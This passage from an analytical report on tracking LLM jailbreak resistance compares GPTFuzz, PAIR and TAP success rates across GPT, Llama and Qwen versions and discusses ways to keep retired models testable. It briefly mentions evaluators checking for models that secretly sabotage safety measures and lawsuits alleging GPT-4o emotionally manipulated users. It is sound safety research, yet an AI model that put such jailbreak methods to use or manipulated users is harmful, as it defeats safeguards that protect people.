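All three attacks became less successful at five of the seven steps between successive snapshots in the three GPT families, and more successful at the other two. GPT-4o became more resistant at both of its steps, although PAIR's success rate barely fell at the second. Liu and colleagues think OpenAI trained GPT-4o against jailbreaks because jailbreaks had become a popular research topic in 2024. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

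Their explanation for the resistance of `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` is weaker. They cite new systems that OpenAI announced for enforcing its usage policies. The same announcement introduced GPTs, the custom chatbots that people can build inside ChatGPT, so the systems may have had nothing to do with the model in the API.

Oddly, the June 2023 GPT-4 answered 46.3% of the plain requests but only 37.5% of those that TAP had rewritten, so the attack made a harmful answer less likely. Many of the successes in the table may therefore come from requests that GPT-4 would have answered without an attack.

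For the open families, the fairest comparison uses only models trained to hold a conversation. Each row below runs from the oldest version to the newest, with the same average over three attacks:

| Family and size | Versions | Plain request | Average of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B and 8B | 2, 3 | 0.0%, 3.1% | 41.7%, 35.0% |
| Llama 70B | 2, 3 | 0.0%, 8.8% | 45.2%, 45.2% |
| Qwen 7B and 8B | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 75.0%, 68.8%, 60.0%, 9.4% | 84.8%, 84.6%, 81.9%, 83.1% |
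| Qwen 32B | 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 36.9%, 30.6%, 13.7% | 80.4%, 81.7%, 83.6% |
| Qwen 72B | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 78.1%, 31.2%, 8.1% | 73.6%, 79.8%, 80.2% |

Qwen models became much better at refusing plain requests but no better at resisting these attacks. The share of plain requests that the 72B model answered fell from 78% to 8%, while the average attack success rate against it rose by nearly 7 points. Llama 3 was somewhat more resistant than Llama 2 at the smaller size. At the larger size, the average stayed the same because gains against GPTFuzz and PAIR offset a loss against TAP.

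Liu and colleagues describe Llama 3 as much worse than Llama 2 in all their tests. For jailbreaks, they base this largely on results from base models, which have been through pre-training but no safety training. The average jailbreak success rate was 12.5% for the smaller Llama 2 base model and 54.4% for the smaller Llama 3 base model. However, base models rarely refuse anything. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about culture and found refusal rates near zero for base checkpoints. It also found that OLMo-32B refused more often as it went through its later training stages.

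Yet Liu and colleagues' tests scored any failure to give a relevant answer as a rejection, which is probably why the Llama base models appeared to reject at least 95% of plain requests. The change from 12.5% to 54.4% may mostly mean that the newer base model was better at answering questions.

Jailbreak resistance changed differently in the open and closed families. Between May and November 2024, the average attack success rate against GPT-4o fell by about 20 points. Alibaba released Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 in the same period, and from one to the other the average fell by less than 3 points at the 7B size and rose slightly at 72B. A researcher who used Qwen as a stand-in for GPT-4o would have missed nearly all of the improvement. Huang and colleagues found that both Llama and GPT models became more resistant, but they used different attacks and a different judge, so whether open and closed families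 show the same trend may depend on which attacks a team chooses.

Even a closely related closed model can be a poor guide to another model's jailbreak resistance. OpenAI released the last GPT-4 Turbo snapshot in April 2024 and the first GPT-4o snapshot in May. PAIR succeeded 36.6% of the time on the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot and 89.4% on the GPT-4o snapshot, so using either score to estimate the other would have given an error of more than 50 percentage points. The attacks also ranked differently on the two models. GPTFuzz was by far the most successful attack on GPT-4 Turbo but, by a small margin, the least successful on GPT-4o.

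Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024. For lack of time, they limited these weekly tests to misclassification, in which small changes to a text, such as typos or synonyms, cause a model to label it wrongly. The tests therefore don't show how jailbreak resistance changed between releases. GPT-3.5's results shifted in mid-February, when OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. (The paper gives the year as 2023 in places, evidently a misprint.) GPT-4's results barely changed.

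Misclassification results cannot replace the missing measurements of jailbreak resistance over time. Of the three GPT-3.5 snapshots, `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` resisted jailbreaks best but did worst on misclassification. When the alias moved in February, the average jailbreak success rate probably changed very little, since the two snapshots involved scored 77.3% and 74.4%.

A team with a new attack can still run it on all 23 open models in the study, but on only two of the ten GPT snapshots. OpenAI has also retired the GPT-4 judge, but the team can repeat the old attacks on the open models and score all the results with a different judge.

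### From an open trend to a closed one

An argument that closed models have become more resistant because open ones have rests on four premises:

1. Open and closed models of the same period received similar safety training.
2. They are similarly capable, so an attack that one can follow, the other can follow too.
3. Their developers had similar knowledge of existing attacks.
4. Safeguards outside the weights do not decide the outcome.

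The first premise is doubtful even among open models. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B came out within two months of each other in 2024 and are about the same size, but the attacks succeeded 35% of the time on one and 85% on the other. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on about 20,000 safety examples:

| | Original Qwen2 7B | After safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 68.8% | 18.8% |
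| GPTFuzz | 86.3% | 56.2% |
| PAIR | 83.1% | 13.7% |
| TAP | 84.4% | 9.4% |

A modest amount of extra training was therefore enough to change a model's resistance completely. A model's release date is weak evidence of whether its developer did such training, and developers of closed models publish too few details for outsiders to match their models with open ones. The extra training also reduced accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive from 84% to 52%, which might discourage some developers from doing the same.

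Differences in capability may matter less for attacks such as PAIR and TAP, which mostly produce prompts in ordinary language. Among the Llama 2 chat models, the average success rate was 41.7% at 7B, 36.7% at 13B and 45.2% at 70B, with no clear effect of size. More demanding attacks, such as those that use a code, could fail on a 7B model because it isn't capable enough. Larger open models such as Kimi K3 are better stand-ins for testing such attacks, for teams that can afford to run them.

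Similar exposure to known attacks is also hard to establish. Every developer can read the same papers, but the Qwen results suggest that Qwen's developers concentrated on plain requests while OpenAI also made progress against automated attacks. After release, a provider can respond to a new attack on a closed model by adding a filter, but already downloaded copies of an open checkpoint stay as they are. Attackers can also use an open model's weights to design an attack for it, as Agnihotri and colleagues did. A high success rate for such an attack does not imply that it would work on a closed model.

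The premise about outside safeguards is the least credible for current commercial models. Researchers cannot use a trend in open-weight models to predict the effect of filters such as those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They can put their own filters around an open model, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense* did, but those filters will differ from a provider's private ones. The premise is more reasonable for older models that providers served with few filters.

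Open models are more useful for disproving general claims. For example, the Qwen 72B results are a counterexample to the claim that every new generation of models is harder to jailbreak, regardless of how OpenAI's models changed. Open models are also good for comparing judges, or for checking that attack code works before a team spends money on an API. None of these uses requires an open model to resemble a closed one.

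### Which missing scores can be recovered

DeepSeek pointed the name `deepseek-chat` at a series of models, but it also published the weights of V3 and its successors up to V3.2. Researchers can therefore measure the jailbreak resistance of these versions. The result applies to the weights as run with the researcher's chat template and system prompt. It will match the old API only if DeepSeek added no filters or hidden instructions. Hosted versions of open models sometimes differ from the published weights, as Gao and colleagues found for Llama.

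Published weights can also help identify which model an old paper tested when it names only `deepseek-chat`. If the original team saved the model's answers, another team can compare them with answers from each candidate checkpoint, using a method such as Zhu and colleagues' rank test. This may rule out some candidates without identifying the exact checkpoint, because successive releases can give very similar answers.

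xAI has released some models after using them commercially, with mixed results for researchers. It published Grok-1 in March 2024. According to Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, these were the weights of a base model from October 2023 that xAI had not fine-tuned for any particular task. They cannot provide a missing score for the Grok chatbot of that time, since the chatbot's later training is absent.

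Grok 2 is more useful because xAI released the fully trained model in August 2025. A researcher can run a 2026 attack on it and get a score that was impossible to obtain while the weights were private. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence allows free use for research but forbids using it to develop or train other large AI models. Running Grok 2 requires eight GPUs with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, and no hosting company offers it through Hugging Face.

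It is less clear whether a new score for Grok 2 can be compared with an old one. Musk called the released model Grok 2.5, but the download page lists it as Grok 2 and gives no dated API name, so a score published in 2024 may belong to a slightly different model. The European Open Source AI Index found no accompanying paper and only usage information on the download page, so the release has no official safety results to check against. It also includes no base weights, so researchers cannot compare the model before and after its safety training. They could still repeat an old attack on the released weights. A result close to the published score would be some evidence that the models were the same, but not proof.

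xAI has not yet released Grok 3's weights. When it released Grok 2's, Musk said that Grok 3's would follow in about six months (Alomar, 2025, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*). He confirmed the plan in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). A year after the original promise, 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* described the weights as still unreleased. *xAI models* lists the model as retired from the API. If xAI publishes the right weights, researchers will be able to test Grok 3's jailbreak resistance even years later, including against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

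For retired models without published weights, such as Claude Opus 4 and the original GPT-4, outsiders have only saved prompts and answers to work from, and these are not enough to recover x. A score from Llama or Qwen would belong in a separate column. GPT-4o will also be retired without published weights in January, unless OpenAI releases them, as some users have campaigned for it to do.

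## Ways to keep old models testable

By mid-January, OpenAI will have shut down GPT-5, o3 and its last GPT-4o snapshots, and nobody with ordinary access will be able to try new attacks on them. Researchers can prepare by testing the models while they are still available, but only the developer can restore access to a retired closed model.

### Testing models together before a shutdown

During the notice period before a retirement, the old model and its replacement are usually both available. OpenAI advises customers to "run representative requests against both models" before they switch. A jailbreak team can do the same with harmful requests, using the same attacks, budget and judge on the same day. This gives the team the old model's score for every attack it knows of. The team still relies on the provider's statement of which model answered, but it doesn't have to rely on the developer's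 own results.

Running ten attacks on 200 requests each, with five tries per request, produces 10,000 answers per model, which cost $100 at an assumed price of one cent per answer. The staff time needed to get the attacks working and check the judge against human labels will cost much more.

Teams will have to do this regularly, since OpenAI has already scheduled the shutdown of GPT-5.1 for April 1, 2027.

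### Linking generations through a shared model

Tests run before a model's shutdown cannot include attacks that appear later. Researchers can still estimate how well a later attack would have worked on the old model if they tested a third model alongside both the old one and the new one.

Suppose that model A retires before model C appears, and that model B overlaps with both. A team tests A and B with one set of attacks, and later tests B and C with a newer and stronger set:

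| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attacks | 60% | 40% | not tested |
| Newer attacks | not tested | 70% | 50% |

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, p ÷ (1 − p). With the older attacks, the odds are 1.5 for A and 0.67 for B, so B's odds are 0.44 times A's. With the newer attacks, they are 2.33 for B and 1 for C, so C's odds are 0.43 times B's. Multiplying the two odds ratios links C to A:

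0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19.

Against the same attacks, C's odds of being jailbroken would be about a fifth of A's. The newer attacks would have succeeded about 84% of the time against A, compared with 50% against C. Comparing A's measured 60% with C's 50% would miss most of the improvement, because C was tested with stronger attacks. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to compare two drugs that have each been tested against a third.

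Odds work better here than percentage points. A scored 20 points higher than B with the older attacks. If B had scored 85% with the newer ones, adding 20 points would give A an impossible 105%, while applying the odds ratio from the older attacks would give 93%.

Each link adds its own error. For two models tested on n independent requests each, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

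√[1 ÷ (n × p₁ × (1 − p₁)) + 1 ÷ (n × p₂ × (1 − p₂))].

With 200 requests per test, the standard error of the log ratio is about 0.20 for the link from A to B and 0.21 for the link from B to C. Multiplying the ratios adds their logarithms, so the squared standard errors also add, and the combined standard error is 0.29. The 95% range for the final ratio is 0.11 to 0.34. A single link of this quality could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and a chain of five by about 2.5.

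More requests would reduce these errors, but they would not help if the models rank differently under different attacks. The calculation assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same for the newer attacks as for the older ones. The results of Liu and colleagues, who ran three attacks on ten GPT snapshots, allow a check. In the table below, GPTFuzz plays the part of the older attacks, and the estimates treat the old model's score for PAIR or TAP as missing:

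| Old model | Shared model | Newer attack | Estimate for the old model | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | PAIR | 91% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | TAP | 89% | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | PAIR | 94% | 37% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | TAP | 87% | 28% |

Linking worked fairly well between two snapshots of GPT-4o. It failed completely between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, because the two models are vulnerable to different attacks.

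The odds ratio of GPT-4o to GPT-4 Turbo varied widely by attack, from 0.57 for GPTFuzz to 9.5 for TAP and 14.6 for PAIR. A team that ran all three attacks while both models were available would have seen this variation. Between the two GPT-4o snapshots, the ratio stayed within 0.33 to 0.71. Researchers should therefore run several very different attacks before a shutdown, publish the ratio for each, and link the models only if the ratios roughly agree. Even then, a new kind of attack may give a different ratio.

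The shared model also has to stay the same between the two rounds. If the provider added a filter to B that cut its score with the newer attacks from 70% to 50%, C would look no better than B, and the final ratio would be 0.44 instead of 0.19. Repeating some of the older attacks on B in the later round would reveal the change. An open-weight checkpoint would not change or be retired, but resistance can change so differently in open and closed model families that a link through Llama or Qwen would be hard to trust.

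### Comparisons run by developers

A developer that has kept an old model's weights can run the new attack on that model instead of estimating the missing score. Six of the nine providers in the survey by Abraham and Bucknall already compare safety results between versions. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro gives changes in refusal rates since Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 compares it with earlier Opus models. Meta compared Llama 4 with Llama 3.3 on cyberattacks, weapons and child safety.

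Comparisons between new and old models would be more useful for tracking jailbreak resistance if developers ran the strongest current attacks on several older generations and named the model snapshots they tested and the judge that scored the responses. Readers also need to know whether the developer retested the old model or copied its score from an earlier report, because earlier scores can be wrong. For example, xAI's report on Grok 4.1 corrected an error in a previous report.

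The extra cost is small for a company that already runs these tests on its new model. The larger problem is that readers have to trust a company that benefits from showing progress and chooses which attacks to include.

Testing by a competitor reduces this problem, because a competitor has little reason to hide weaknesses, though it may have reason to exaggerate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well. The two companies could repeat the exercise with retired models, for example by giving each other temporary access whenever either publishes a new attack.

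### Preserved weights and access on request

An old model can't be tested again if its developer deletes the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step" that would let it make old models available again.

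Preserving an old model is not enough to compare its jailbreak resistance with a newer model's. Anthropic also promised a report on each model's deployment, including an interview with the model, but it did not promise to preserve the safety classifiers, system prompts or serving software it would need to recreate the original service. Its promise to preserve models would also lapse if the company ceased to exist.

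Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to "grant access liberally" but makes no promise for other models.

A researcher with this access could try an attack from December 2026 on a model from early 2024, a test that retirement usually prevents. Anthropic names researchers among those who value the model but doesn't mention jailbreak tests, so it is unclear whether it would approve a request for this purpose. A team that applies should state its purpose and get written permission, since it could otherwise lose its account for sending many harmful requests.

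Opus 3 is also an unusual choice for a comparison over time. Anthropic kept it partly because of its character and described it as the company's most aligned model when it came out. That doesn't necessarily make it hard to jailbreak. But if companies keep only the old models they are proudest of, comparisons may understate progress, just as they would if companies withdrew their least safe models early. Anthropic also now lists Opus 3 among its watermarked models, so the served system has changed since 2024.

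OpenAI's offer to keep retired models running is aimed at customers. In its documentation, OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date and tells them to contact its sales team, but it lists no price or terms for research. A company whose product depends on GPT-4o might find this worthwhile, but a university team that needs the model for two days probably could not afford to reserve the hardware. When OpenAI shut down Codex in 2023, it gave researchers special access, but only for a limited time.

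### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators could run a new attack on an old model without the weights leaving the company. Readers would still have to trust the developer to load the right model, but not to run the test or report the score.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six-member team uses company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. The stated aim is to give the public evidence about the risks of building Anthropic's models. The announced work does not include comparisons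 with retired models.

At OpenAI, four organisations have more specific tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as a review of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes what each organisation will do:

| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly act against their developers' intentions or try to sabotage safety measures |
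| Goodfire | Analyse signals inside models and monitor their training |
| METR | Look for unusual behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewards) that internal checks may have missed |
| Transluce | Check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and other violations |

None of these tasks is a jailbreak test on a retired model. They mostly concern what models might do on their own, while jailbreak research studies what users can make them do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes a team of six that will spend four months studying models in training, in tests and in use inside OpenAI. OpenAI's earlier programme of outside testing also focused on new models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given independent evaluators early versions of its models before release.

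Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms for outside access to models. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can run some of their own tests and ask for more access, and they will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results for internal models.

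These terms leave some room for a test on an old model. Transluce could ask for a retired model, and the ban on publishing results for internal models should not apply to one the public has already used. But jailbreak tests would go beyond the pilot's subject, and OpenAI could refuse.

The right to redact is a drawback. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That reason would hardly apply to an attack success rate for a two-year-old model. A company might have better grounds for withholding the attack itself, particularly if it still worked on current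 models.

A delay before publication would cause less trouble, because a score that measures a trend over several years would lose little by appearing a few weeks late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

Some researchers doubt that the programme gives evaluators enough access for its existing tasks. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot seems much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. To add retired models, the programme would have to give evaluators a working copy of the old model, a record of its original safeguards and permission to publish the scores, which is less than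 employee-level access.

### The campaign to release GPT-4o

If a company releases a model's weights, anyone can test future attacks on it without the company's permission. GPT-4o's supporters have asked OpenAI to release its weights, mostly for reasons unrelated to jailbreak research. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), many miss the model's conversational style, and some regarded it as a companion.

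A petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026. A separate February petition to release the weights under a non-commercial research licence had 472. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, which also allows commercial use. In October, a supporter known as BlueBeba proposed an archive policy for retired models, under which OpenAI would publish the weights but keep the training data and methods private. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded.

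Which version is released matters for jailbreak research. The GPT-4o snapshots that Liu and colleagues tested are all from 2024. Releasing the March 2025 weights would let researchers try new attacks on a model from that time, but not add to the existing results for the earlier snapshots. Releasing the November 2024 snapshot would let them do both.

GPT-4o's weights alone would not recreate the model as ChatGPT users knew it. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described this as a safety measure. A jailbreak that works on the weights might have failed in ChatGPT because the message would have gone to the other model.

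The coalition argues that releasing the weights would be safe because in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings are relevant, but they do not cover every kind of harm. Several lawsuits allege that the model emotionally manipulated users in long conversations. OpenAI also could not withdraw the weights if their release caused further harm.

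As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the weights. Keeping them would cost little and expose nobody to the model, and would leave later access possible.

### The developers' reasons and some replies

Anthropic retires models mainly because of the "cost and complexity" of serving them, which it says grows roughly in line with their number. This is a good reason not to offer every old model to every customer all the time. But researchers could manage if the company brought back selected models for a week or two each year and ran the latest attacks on them.

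Storing an old model and running it only for short testing periods would cost far less than serving it permanently, even though engineers would have to keep old software working or adapt the model to new hardware. Kimi K3, a large open model, has 1.56 terabytes of weights and needs at least twenty GPUs. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, storing the weights costs about $39 a month. At an assumed $2 per GPU per hour, running twenty GPUs costs about $350,000 for a year or $6,700 for a week. These estimates are rough, and the sizes of the closed models are not public.

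Developers also have to protect weights from theft. A competitor with stolen weights could copy years of work, and a criminal could remove the safeguards through further training. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights or sending them to universities, but a much weaker one against access through an API or in the company's own offices. In those cases the weights stay on the company's machines, where it has to protect them anyway if it has promised to preserve them.

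An old model may also be easier to misuse. If a new attack works on GPT-4o but not on its successors, reopening GPT-4o to the public would give attackers a vulnerable model that OpenAI can no longer justify offering as a product. Limiting access to a few vetted teams, with monitoring and a fixed end date, would avoid most of this risk. Older models are also usually less capable, so their harmful answers are often less useful. Anthropic evidently considered the risk acceptable for Opus 3, which every paying user of its chatbot can still use.

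Researchers would also have to accept some limits. A company can reasonably ask who they are, how they will store dangerous answers and when they will disclose a new attack. It has less reason to choose only friendly teams or to demand a veto over their scores.

### Version hashes and trusted hardware

When a developer makes an old model available again, researchers need to know that it is the same model. Replicate's hashes partly solve this problem, because the company also keeps earlier versions available through its API. Someone who recorded a hash in 2025 can use it to request the same version in 2026. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that a commercial host can offer fixed versions.

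Developers of closed models could publish hashes in their safety reports, since a hash of the weights doesn't reveal them. With separate hashes for the weights, the classifiers and the system prompt, researchers could also see which part had changed. The company would have to hash a short system prompt together with secret random text, or outsiders could guess the prompt and check their guesses against the hash.

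As with open checkpoints, a published hash does not prove which files produced an answer, but trusted hardware can provide that proof. A protected area of the chip computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the provider cannot read. The user checks the signature and compares the signed hash with the published one.

Cai and colleagues measured what this protection costs in speed. They ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without it:

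| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 |

When many requests were processed at once, as in busy commercial services, total output fell by less than 3%. The test used an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, so the loss could differ for a model spread over many GPUs.

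Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. They would also need to inspect the software that runs the model, which Cai and colleagues think should be open source. The provider would have to adopt the whole system. Hashes and trusted hardware would prevent the kind of mistake that Google's rerouting can cause, but they would not bring back a retired model.

### Duties to disclose changes

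Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would oblige providers to act when a served system changes. Three kinds of event would trigger a duty:

| Trigger | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model refuses far fewer requests in a fixed safety test, or gains a dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
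| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, routing rule or tokenizer | Disclose the change within a set period |

The component trigger would help jailbreak researchers most. In the earlier example, where an attack's successes fell from 40 to 10, a dated entry for a new classifier would have pointed to the likely cause without describing the defence. Repeated safety evaluations could also give comparable scores from before and after a change, if they included jailbreaks and the provider published the results. But no trigger would require a provider to keep the earlier version running.

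The proposal does not set the thresholds, and setting them would be difficult. If a provider knows which prompts determine whether it must report a change, it can keep the answers to those prompts stable while other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but they accept that this would not entirely solve the problem. They also expect providers to object to the cost, the risk of audits and the loss of flexibility. In their view, aviation and medicine show that industries can work under such rules, although the risks differ.

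Existing law is much vaguer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply, including how to report updates. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. The European Commission's guidelines give a rough threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. A new filter or system prompt may block an attack completely while using hardly any computing power.

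The Code also asks companies that sign it to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for ten years. This could help a future researcher find out what a company said about a retired model, but the company does not have to keep the model itself.

The United States has no general federal law on the subject. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It is unclear whether a new filter would count as a substantial modification. The Act does not require companies to keep retired models available for testing.

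### Permission to test

A provider's terms may discourage researchers from testing models before a shutdown, as the survey found for six of the nine developers. Hosts can have such terms too, so moving to another host after a model's retirement may bring a new contractual problem. Together AI, for example, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect good-faith testing for research, auditing or public policy. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The burden on providers would be modest, and readers could rely on independent results instead of the provider's own.

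For jailbreak research, the rule would need to cover account restrictions as well as benchmarking clauses. A right to publish scores is of little use to a team that loses access halfway through a test, especially in the last week before a shutdown. It would also be better for the team to notify the provider after collecting the answers and before publishing them, because a provider that can identify the account before testing could apply different safeguards to it.
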